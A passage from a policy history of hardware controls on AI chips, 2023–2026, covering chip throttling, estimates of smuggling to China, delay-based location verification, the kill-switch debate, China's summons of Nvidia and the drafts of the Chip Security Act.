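| Main cache eight times slower to reply | Almost unchanged | Down 80% |

At an 80% cut, a task takes five times as long. Reading a prompt reuses the same data many times, so it slows down when the cache is too small to hold that data. Writing an answer involves less calculation for each piece of data, so the chip has little else to do while it waits for a slow reply.

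Reducing the speed of the chip's internal network slowed the reading stage even more, by 87%. The team left such controls out of its main design because they would also slow other kinds of work. It also rejected one way of shrinking the cache because the slowdown was erratic, and a smaller cut could cause a greater slowdown than a larger one.

The chosen controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible addition to a modern chip. After a change, the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second at the A100's normal clock speed. These results are encouraging about the amount of added hardware and the speed, but a real chip might behave differently, and the A100 dates from 2020.

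The simulations covered models answering prompts. Training, like reading a prompt, processes many tokens at once and reuses a lot of data, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. The controls might therefore help enforce a training limit, although the team did not design them for that.

A person or system still has to decide when to slow the chip. Ma and Forzani leave detecting dangerous behaviour to other researchers and assume that neither the AI model nor a human attacker can alter the chip's circuits. They suggest that a trusted authority send a signed command, but an owner who controls the chip's connections could block it. To work against an uncooperative owner, the chip would have to run slowly by default and need a current licence to run at full speed.

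Such a licence would make mistakes less harmful, because a law-abiding data centre whose renewal went missing would slow down instead of stopping. The penalty would also be weaker, because 10,000 chips running at a fifth of their normal speed would still provide about as much computing power as 2,000 unrestricted ones.

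## The turn to export-control enforcement and chip location, 2023–2026

While engineers worked on chips that could enforce a training limit, policy advisers in Washington increasingly asked for something simpler, a chip that could show it was not in China. By mid-2025, American officials were most interested in this use of hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). The change began before there was much public evidence of smuggling, and many researchers kept working on treaties.

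### The first use in each text

A rough way to measure the shift is to compare the first use each major text gives for its proposals. Three of these texts are about smuggling. Fist and Grunewald wrote two of them for CNAS, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) and *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Brass and Aarne wrote the third, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

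| Date | Text | First use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Shavit's design | Checking compliance with rules on large training runs |
| October 2023 | CNAS | Detecting smuggling, through a register and inspections |
| October 2023 | BIS's request for comments | Limiting what buyers could train on exported chips |
| January 2024 | CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* | Enforcing export controls |
| January 2024 | RAND's working paper | Qualifying for an exemption from export controls |
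| 2024 | IAPS | Detecting smuggling |
| August 2024 | The FlexHEG memo | Supporting international agreements |
| December 2024 | CNAS | Detecting and deterring smuggling |
| April 2025 | The FlexHEG papers | Supporting international agreements |
| May 2025 | O'Gara and colleagues | Verifying that developers and countries follow safety rules |
| June 2025 | CNAS | Detecting smuggling |

This measure is crude, since a paper written for the Commerce Department will naturally begin with exports, but it dates the turn fairly well. Export controls became the leading use between March 2023 and January 2024, and after that the leading use depended largely on the intended reader. Aarne, for example, co-wrote CNAS's January 2024 report and the location paper, which put export controls first, and the FlexHEG designs, which put treaties first.

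Treaties became less prominent in the texts about exports. Brass and Aarne mention treaty verification only in a table of adversaries, in the same row as the most difficult export cases. In December 2024 CNAS put "future international agreements" third on a list of four benefits, in the same item as the reporting rules of Executive Order 14110. O'Gara and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that enforcement would build "confidence in mutual compliance" and so encourage countries to cooperate on safety.

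The preferred mechanism also changed. The January 2024 designs would have restricted what an exported chip could do, through a licence or a limit on its connections. By June 2025, CNAS was recommending software that would only help show the chip's location.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody knew in 2023 how many chips smugglers were bringing into China. In June, CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) cited a report that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already there, but did not establish how many had arrived illegally. Fist and Grunewald's best guess that October was that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand.

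Fist and Grunewald also simulated a serious smuggling effort and estimated that it could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Under other plausible assumptions, the estimates ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. They said the simulation mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was possible.

They proposed a register of exported chips and random inspections. If smugglers had taken 10,000 chips from a stock of a million, 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, by a calculation much like Shavit's. Repeating the check every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. The full programme would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for staff. Having owners post the selected chips to an American trade office could save money, with a deadline too short for them to fetch smuggled chips from China first.

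Allen told the House science committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told Allen that such operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024 reporters at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. To prepare for inspections, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

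By June 2025, Fist and Grunewald had enough reported cases to model chip smuggling in 2024. In one route they modeled, shell companies bought small batches from resellers and sent them on. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies outside China, bought chips in bulk and re-exported some of them. They ran the model repeatedly with different values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and got a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips. They also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they considered those data unreliable.

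Two later estimates also covered 2025. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure forward. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined a count of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of sales inside China.

| Estimate | Years | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
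| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 chips | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024–2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were faster than an H100, so the totals are higher in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed. ChinaTalk's central figure is 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's is about 660,000, which would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.

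These numbers are probably the source of a figure that has since become common in Washington. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for CSET, cites an estimate of "over 450,000" smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is closer to that figure than Epoch AI's 466,000, but it counts H100 equivalents, while Epoch AI's counts chips. If ChinaTalk is the source, the number of chips should be 378,000.

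The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the Chinese market. That method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Those ranges allow a total anywhere from about 7,800 chips to 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how uncertain the total remains given the available reporting.

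The count of diverted chips relies on allegations, mostly from two cases. Epoch AI found allegations covering about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and these two cases account for almost 90% of them. In one, prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

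Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. It also assumed that investigators and reporters had detected only about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. That assumption affects the total more than any single case does. Other evidence does not depend on these models. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips were possibly reaching China illegally, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

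So smuggling on a large scale is well established, while the total could easily be half or twice the central estimates.

### Why the emphasis changed

Evidence of smuggling cannot explain the first turn to export enforcement, because most of that evidence appeared after the January 2024 designs. When CNAS put export enforcement first, Fist, who co-wrote the report, had just estimated that smugglers were moving only hundreds of chips a year. The authors expected that number to grow, however, so fear of future smuggling may have played a part.

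The Commerce Department's interest in such hardware better explains the timing. In its October 2023 rule, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for hardware that could justify an exemption from its controls. RAND looked for designs that might qualify, and Brass and Aarne cited the section containing this request when they proposed location checks. In December 2024 CNAS quoted the request as a sign that safer chips might avoid new restrictions. Researchers with ideas for export enforcement therefore knew which agency could adopt them, and could tell chip makers that adding the hardware might let them sell more chips.

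Treaty verification had no comparable customer, because no government was close to an agreement limiting AI training. That was also true when Shavit published in March 2023, so the lack of a treaty better explains why treaty designs were not built than why other researchers turned to export-control enforcement ten months later. The lack of a treaty did influence the FlexHEG team, which counted on export controls to create a market for hardware that a treaty might use later.

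Smuggling matters much more for the second change, from restricting chips to locating them. Fist and Grunewald provide a useful test because they wrote about smuggling twice. In 2023 they recommended a chip register and inspections, but no new features on the chips. In 2025, with a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in a year, they asked chip designers to add location software, partly because it would supply "valuable data on the scale of chip smuggling". They also noted that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year, which made an automated check appealing.

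Technical ease also favored location checks. In December 2024 CNAS described country-level checks as "implementable immediately", but wanted more research on mechanisms with higher stakes. Brass and Aarne thought software on existing Nvidia and AMD chips would probably be enough. They accepted that a determined state could get around it, but argued that "something is better than nothing". That standard is sensible for catching smugglers, some of whom will be careless, but poor for a treaty, where a single undetected violation might matter a great deal.

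President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the reporting rules that CNAS had hoped HEMs would help enforce. But concern about chips reaching China continued under his administration. Its AI plan directed officials to explore location verification, according to the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group. In August 2025, a senior official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips (Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025)).

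Location checks also suited an administration that wanted to sell more American chips. The CAIS Action Fund argued that without them, BIS had to choose between broad restrictions, which would send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and more exports, which would increase smuggling. This argument could appeal both to politicians who wanted tighter controls and to those who wanted more sales. It probably helps explain why Congress took up a bill on chip location, the Chip Security Act, and not one on training limits. Think tanks had already worked out the idea before it gained political support in 2025.

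### What a fast reply proves

A satellite receiver is an unreliable way to locate a chip because satellite signals are easy to fake. Brass and Aarne cite an attack that cost about $200. The signals also often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. An internet address is no more reliable, because the chip's owner can route traffic through another country.

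Delay-based location verification relies on the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server, called a landmark, sits in a known place. To check a chip, it does the following:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. It halves the time to get the one-way delay, and multiplies by the speed of the signal.

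Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The greatest possible distance D, in kilometres, for a one-way delay of T milliseconds is therefore:

D = 200 × T

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, and signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip would be within 1,500 km.

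The measured travel time includes the time the chip takes to sign the number, so a signing time of 2 milliseconds makes the calculated distance limit 200 km too high. This delay makes the test less precise, but it cannot make a distant chip look close.

Timing also reveals forwarded messages, which remote attestation alone cannot detect. If someone in Singapore forwarded the landmark's number to a chip in Shenzhen, the signed answer would take at least 26 milliseconds to come back.

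A slow reply shows very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds to get back to the Singapore landmark, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen, Bangkok, Jakarta and Singapore itself. Detours and queues also slow internet traffic, and the total delay does not show how much of it is due to distance. In the data that Brass and Aarne used, round trips between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, while those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away, took about 349.

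One worked example uses a landmark in Osaka to check a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo. The one-way delay from a data centre in Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. The delay from Shanghai was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, far more than the roughly 1,400 km between Osaka and Shanghai. A chip with the second result could be inside or outside China, so its owner would have failed to prove that it was outside, and an official could ask why.

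The method needs landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be. Brass and Aarne thought several landmarks would cover a region such as South America, which is far from any restricted country, while major cities in East Asia might need one each. They expected a few dozen to be enough worldwide. At the top of their cost estimates, 50 servers would cost $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run, so their total of less than $1 million would cover about two and a half years. That total doesn't include the cost of investigators to follow up on slow replies.

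The test is harder near borders. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign, to tell the two apart. A strict time limit could put many honest owners under suspicion. Brass and Aarne expected from their experiments with measured delays that calculating with the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to clear honest owners' chips more than half the time.

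### How an owner could cheat

An owner can easily delay a chip's replies, but this only makes the chip look more suspicious under a test that requires fast ones. Added delays are a bigger problem for systems that try to estimate a chip's exact location. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers used them to move a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

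Speeding up replies is harder. A direct private line avoids the detours and queues of the public internet, so a chip just across a border might pass a test with a loose time limit, but such a line cannot bring Shenzhen within 10 milliseconds of Singapore. Landmarks are a more promising target, because an attacker who controlled one could make it report fast replies that never happened. They therefore need strong security, and putting them inside China would expose them to the people most interested in tampering with them.

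The worst failure would be a leaked private key, because a computer in Singapore could then use it to pass every check for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

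Most smugglers would not need any of this, because they could disconnect the chip. A location check does not stop a chip from working, and some honest data centres also keep their machines off the internet. The check can still show BIS which chips have stopped responding, and a register would show who last bought them. The smuggled chips would probably stay in China, but the seller would find it harder to get more. That depends on BIS having enough staff to investigate. In June 2025 its total budget was $191 million, and CNAS supported a White House request to raise it to $313 million.

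### The assessments by CNAS and CSET

Burga, an IAPS fellow, wrote the December 2024 working paper with researchers from CNAS. They began by arguing that BIS's list of forbidden buyers is weak because a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to add it to the list. One smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian company and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors before sending them to China.

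The paper described how three mechanisms could serve American policy. Location checks would help find smuggled chips and show which countries or companies were reselling them. Limits on communication between chips would prevent large training runs, and offline licences would stop unauthorised use. The paper recommended that the government pursue location checks immediately and fund research on the other two, because a rushed design might force a choice between security and usability. It also renewed CNAS's earlier proposal to protect chip makers from new export restrictions if they built in agreed security features.

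This made location checks part of a larger programme. The promise of narrower export controls depended on that programme, because a check that only shows where a chip is cannot support a rule that allows some computations and forbids others.

Two years later CSET asked how well location checks would work in practice. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of check for the report *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in October 2026. A useful method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable:

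| Method | CSET's judgement |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria |
| Owners posting chips to inspectors | Not secure enough |
| Inspection by video | Not secure enough |
| Inventory software | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by satellite or network address | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by reply time | Meets all four criteria |

Some of the rejected methods also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The result weakens the case for the cheap postal inspections that Fist and Grunewald suggested in 2023, and the copied serial numbers that Allen described show that a label is not enough to confirm a chip's identity.

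To compare the two remaining methods, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would find and at what cost. Physical inspections found no more chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. This result is strong within the model because it held across many sets of assumptions. It is also unsurprising, since a computer can check thousands of chips for little more than the cost of checking one, while every inspection requires a person to travel.

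Feldgoise said that timing checks have serious limitations, and a cost comparison does not show that they would find most smuggled chips. CSET expected the checks to give investigators leads and to raise costs for smugglers who try to evade them. Those higher costs could deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise called the amount unknowable. CSET also wanted physical inspections to continue, especially to follow up on suspicious results. It recommended that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

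### What a chip's location leaves out

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, another IAPS report, separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and on its use. Timing a chip's replies helps only with the location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example is sound, but the article's conclusion that location tracking is not feasible at scale goes too far, since the timing test needs neither constant tracking nor an exact address.

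Apart from any smuggling, Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. All of those chips could have passed a location check. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, so even a perfect location check would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

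On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule that bars China from renting large quantities of the AI chips it may not buy. The rule also requires licences for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to McGuire. The licences give officials another chance to question a buyer, and location checks could help show that the chips stayed where the buyer said they would. Officials need to know who cloud companies' customers are to enforce the rental ban.

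Shavit's design was meant to establish what a chip was computing, and would have required the developer to account for it. A chip's location reveals almost nothing about this. Even the exact address of a data centre would not show whether its chips were training a model above an agreed limit or answering customers' questions. Brass and Aarne suggested that a precise location system might reveal thousands of chips in one place, and therefore the largest training run that the site could support. But the best methods they found had a typical error of just under 10 km and needed far more landmarks than the simple test for ruling out that a chip is in China.

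## Kill switches, back doors and public reaction, 2024–2026

A chip keeps working whatever the result of a location check, but in public debate people soon confused location checks with ways of turning chips off and called both "kill switches". The confusion had some basis, because researchers had proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence, and in May 2025 a member of Congress wanted to require something similar.

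### From Wired to "bricked" chips

*Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), published in Wired on 25 January 2024, brought CNAS's plan for secure chips to a wider audience. Under the plan, a government or an international regulator could cut off a developer's access to AI training by refusing to renew a chip's operating licence. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the plan, told Knight that the hardware could also block a developer from deploying a model until it had passed a safety test. This would require much more than a licence that counts clock cycles, because the chip would have to confirm which model it was running and that the test result belonged to that model.

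Fist defended such controls by comparing them to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and so make test bans possible. The comparison suits a chip that reports on its use better than one that needs a licence to run, because a seismometer can detect a test but cannot prevent it.

By mid-February, readers of the technology news site Slashdot (2024) were joking about AI systems that learn to hack their kill switches. One reader objected that the proposals described digital rights management (DRM), not kill switches, and predicted that manufacturers would welcome an excuse to charge a periodic licence fee. DRM is a fair description of an operating licence, and Rohlf made the same comparison two months later.

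The idea entered congressional politics on 5 May 2025, when Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported on a bill planned by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who had designed computer chips. The bill would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from booting if they were not licensed under the export controls. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The boot lock would be harder to build, but Foster thought it was time to discuss it with chip makers.

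Headlines emphasised the idea of disabling chips. The full title of PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* said the chips could be "bricked", or made unusable, if they went to China. The headline of Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* used the phrase "kill switch". A boot lock would do less than either term suggests. A locked chip could start again once licensed, and a running chip would presumably continue until its next restart.

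The bill that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced three days later did not include the boot lock. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. The Commerce Department would also have had to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanisms it found appropriate within two years of finishing the study. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US non-profit, took "modify the functionality" to mean slowing chips down or adding a kill switch. That was a reasonable reading, since the purpose of modifying a smuggled chip would be to make it less useful.

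### China's summons of Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to sell in China under US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over relevant documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, Associated Press).

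The regulator gave two grounds. It claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, a point that China's state news agency, Xinhua, repeated in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

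The claim about location had some support, because Foster and others had said publicly that the technology was ready. The claim about shutdown had much less, because Foster had called the boot lock the harder part and the published designs for disabling chips needed new firmware or new circuits. The regulator described no specific flaw in the H20. Still, a Chinese buyer could not rule out a future problem, because Nvidia signs its chips' firmware and could in principle release an update that limited the chips. The buyer could refuse the update, but would then miss security fixes.

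Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) identifies a formal cybersecurity review as a greater danger to Nvidia than the summons or a fine. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the maximum company fine for the violations in question is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The American memory maker Micron failed a cybersecurity review in 2023, less than two months after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

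Nvidia replied immediately that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Within a week it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The company was now assuring Beijing that its chips had no kill switches while telling Washington that they should never have them.

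### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia's main objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of defence, so that one mistake does not disable the whole system. A kill switch gives one party power over every chip, and a thief could take all of that power. By Rohlf's reasoning, the attacker would have to steal the key only once, and each further chip would take almost no extra effort. If the switch were built into the circuits, Nvidia could not remove it after a theft.

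The risk would also fall mostly on innocent customers. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, smuggled chips probably supply only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. Putting a switch in every exported chip would therefore endanger many lawful chips for each smuggled one. Nvidia lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its products. Later versions of the Chip Security Act cover only chips for data centres, so the danger from the Act is smaller than this list suggests, but hospitals and airlines also depend on data centres.

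The company also argues that a kill switch would damage foreign trust in American technology. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A foreign government might trust the current US administration and still worry about how a later one would use the switch in a trade dispute.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that suppliers in Europe or Israel could attract customers by offering chips without American controls, even if the chips were no better, and that Beijing could cite even limited tracking as a reason to buy Chinese chips. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about US control through its software. Those governments also cited rising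 costs, so the case shows that buyers worry about depending on American software, but not how many sales are lost as a result.

Some critics object to mandatory location verification even for chips that nobody could switch off. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would look like growing American control over the technology.

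Nvidia cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a historical example. The chip's failure to find customers supports Nvidia's argument about trust, but it is weaker evidence for the argument about hackers, because the flaw Blaze found mainly helped users avoid government access. Nvidia refers instead to flaws that malicious parties could have exploited.

### The replies

Supporters of location checks reply that reporting where a chip is does not disable it. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign group that presented location checks as an alternative to broad export restrictions, gives the most detailed version of this argument. It describes a software update that would place a chip within about 50 miles. A chip in the wrong country would keep running at full speed. The software would not read the owner's data or reveal what the chip was computing. The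 chip company would receive the location, and would alert the government only if it had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

This answers the argument about a single point of failure fairly well, because an attacker who took over the checking system could produce false reports and misdirect investigators but could not stop a data centre. CSIS objects that any feature that "calls home" gives attackers another way in. That risk is real, especially for a data centre that is normally offline, but it is much smaller than the risk from a shutdown command.

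Another reply is that people already accept such features. Phone owners can locate a lost phone and erase it remotely, and two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. Nvidia answers that phone features are optional and under the user's control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this distinction in support of location checks but leaves out the word "optional", which would not describe a feature required by law.

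These examples show that the technology works, but not that customers will accept it when someone else controls it. A better precedent is Nvidia's 2021 mining limiter, which slowed graphics cards when their owners tried to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia could not trigger it remotely, but it restricted how customers could use a product they had already bought, and they had no choice about it.

### What the bill texts require

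Supporters also say that the bill rules out kill switches. The texts changed considerably over time:

| Text | Disabling a chip | Additional mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Commerce must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips | Commerce must require them |
| House draft, 15 July 2025 | The act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch | Commerce must require them |
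| House amendment, 28 June 2026 | Same rule, and no study of modifying chips | Commerce may require them |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) introduced the clause about kill switches. It also covered geofencing, which would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area. The draft apparently also dropped the study of ways to modify smuggled chips. The clause was still in the bill in March 2026, when the Washington advocacy group FDD Action (2026) said it ensured that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that by then Commerce no longer had to require the additional mechanisms it found appropriate.

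The later texts do not require anyone to disable a chip. The amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) received in June 2026 provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, but this provision does not ban kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the stronger claim that the act "explicitly forbids" them, and CSIS similarly describes a draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

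The June 2026 amendment does not prohibit kill switches outright, which could matter later. It tells Commerce to study tamper protection and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and Commerce may then require the enhancements it chooses. A future Commerce Secretary might argue that this power includes requiring a licence check that stops a chip from working. A court might disagree, since Congress had singled out kill switches as something it was not asking for.

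The protection for cybersecurity also became slightly weaker. Under the July 2025 draft, the act did not direct Commerce to require anything that might "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The 2026 version changed this to "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for a mechanism that adds a small risk. Neither version mentions back doors by name, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the act explicitly forbids them too.

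### Reporting, licence expiry and remote shutdown

Much of this dispute comes from using one phrase for three different things. With *reporting*, a chip supplies evidence about its location or use and keeps working. With *licence expiry*, a chip stops or slows down when its permission runs out. With *remote shutdown*, someone sends a command that turns off a running chip. They fail in different ways:

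| | Reporting | Licence expiry | Remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner disconnects the chip | It keeps working but stops reporting | It works until the licence runs out | It keeps working |
| The controlling office has an outage | Checks pause | Chips stop as their licences run out | Chips keep working |
| A thief steals the controlling office's key | The thief can fake results | The thief can issue licences and unlock chips | The thief can turn off every connected chip |

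CNAS's operating licence and RAND's offline licence are both forms of licence expiry. Petrie's embedded off-switches are too, despite their name, because nobody sends them an "off" signal. Foster's boot lock is similar, but it would check for permission only when the chip starts. Nvidia defines a kill switch as a control that can "remotely disable" a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, which fits remote shutdown best. Few researchers have proposed remote shutdown for smuggled chips, because a smuggler can block the signal.

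Nvidia's warning about hackers is strongest for remote shutdown, since a stolen key could stop 100,000 connected chips within seconds. With licence expiry, a stolen key would instead let chips run without permission. To stop them, an attacker would have to prevent the office from issuing licences, and the chips would then stop gradually as their licences expired. If 100,000 chips had week-long licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and each renewed on its last day, a one-day outage would stop about 14,000. If each renewed three days early, the outage would stop none.

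The objection about trust is much harder to answer in this way. A government can shut down a foreign data centre by refusing to renew a week-long licence almost as surely as by sending a command, with at most a week's delay, so a buyer who fears American pressure would have little reason to prefer the licence. A mechanism that only reports information gives the US government no such power, but a buyer might still fear that a later firmware update will add it. Separate hardware that can only report, or firmware that outsiders can inspect, would reassure a buyer more than a promise from the US government.

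### Effects on the proposals and on buyers

Legislators began dropping the disabling features before China's summons and Nvidia's August statement, so neither can explain why they started. The Senate bill already lacked the boot lock in early May 2025, and the House draft excluded kill switches two weeks before the summons. CSIS says that supporters stressed the bill's narrow scope as industry concerns grew, so earlier lobbying is a plausible cause. The technical difficulty of a boot lock is another. The summons and Nvidia's statement may have made the disabling features harder to revive.

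Researchers continued to work on ways to slow or disable chips. Ma and Forzani published their design for slowing chips by degrees in July 2026, and other engineers worked on licences and off-switches. The disagreement over these controls partly reflects different purposes. Someone trying to contain a dangerous AI system needs a way to stop it, while an export-control agency can get useful leads from a report.

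It is harder to tell whether these fears turned Chinese buyers away from Nvidia. The summons linked the H20 to the American tracking proposals, which Geopolitechs described as the most unusual part of the case. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about back doors in foreign chips and suggested using domestic chips for sensitive work. But the H20 had other problems in China. Two members of the US cabinet had in effect publicly called it a fourth-rate product, and had said selling it could slow Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism rose sharply after those remarks. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, regardless of whether American ones were secure.

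Later events suggest that the alleged back doors were not a decisive obstacle to Chinese purchases. In January 2026, sources told Reuters that China had cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, as the Washington Examiner noted. China reportedly wanted to balance its need for AI chips against support for its own industry. The decision would have been surprising if Chinese officials had been convinced that Nvidia could shut down its chips remotely, though they might have accepted that risk for some commercial uses but not for government systems.

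The Trump administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). It was still allowing H200 sales to China case by case in December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Approvals do not show how many chips buyers took, or why they refused others. A better test would compare Chinese orders for similar chips with and without a location feature, but frequent changes in US export rules and Chinese industrial policy would make this difficult.

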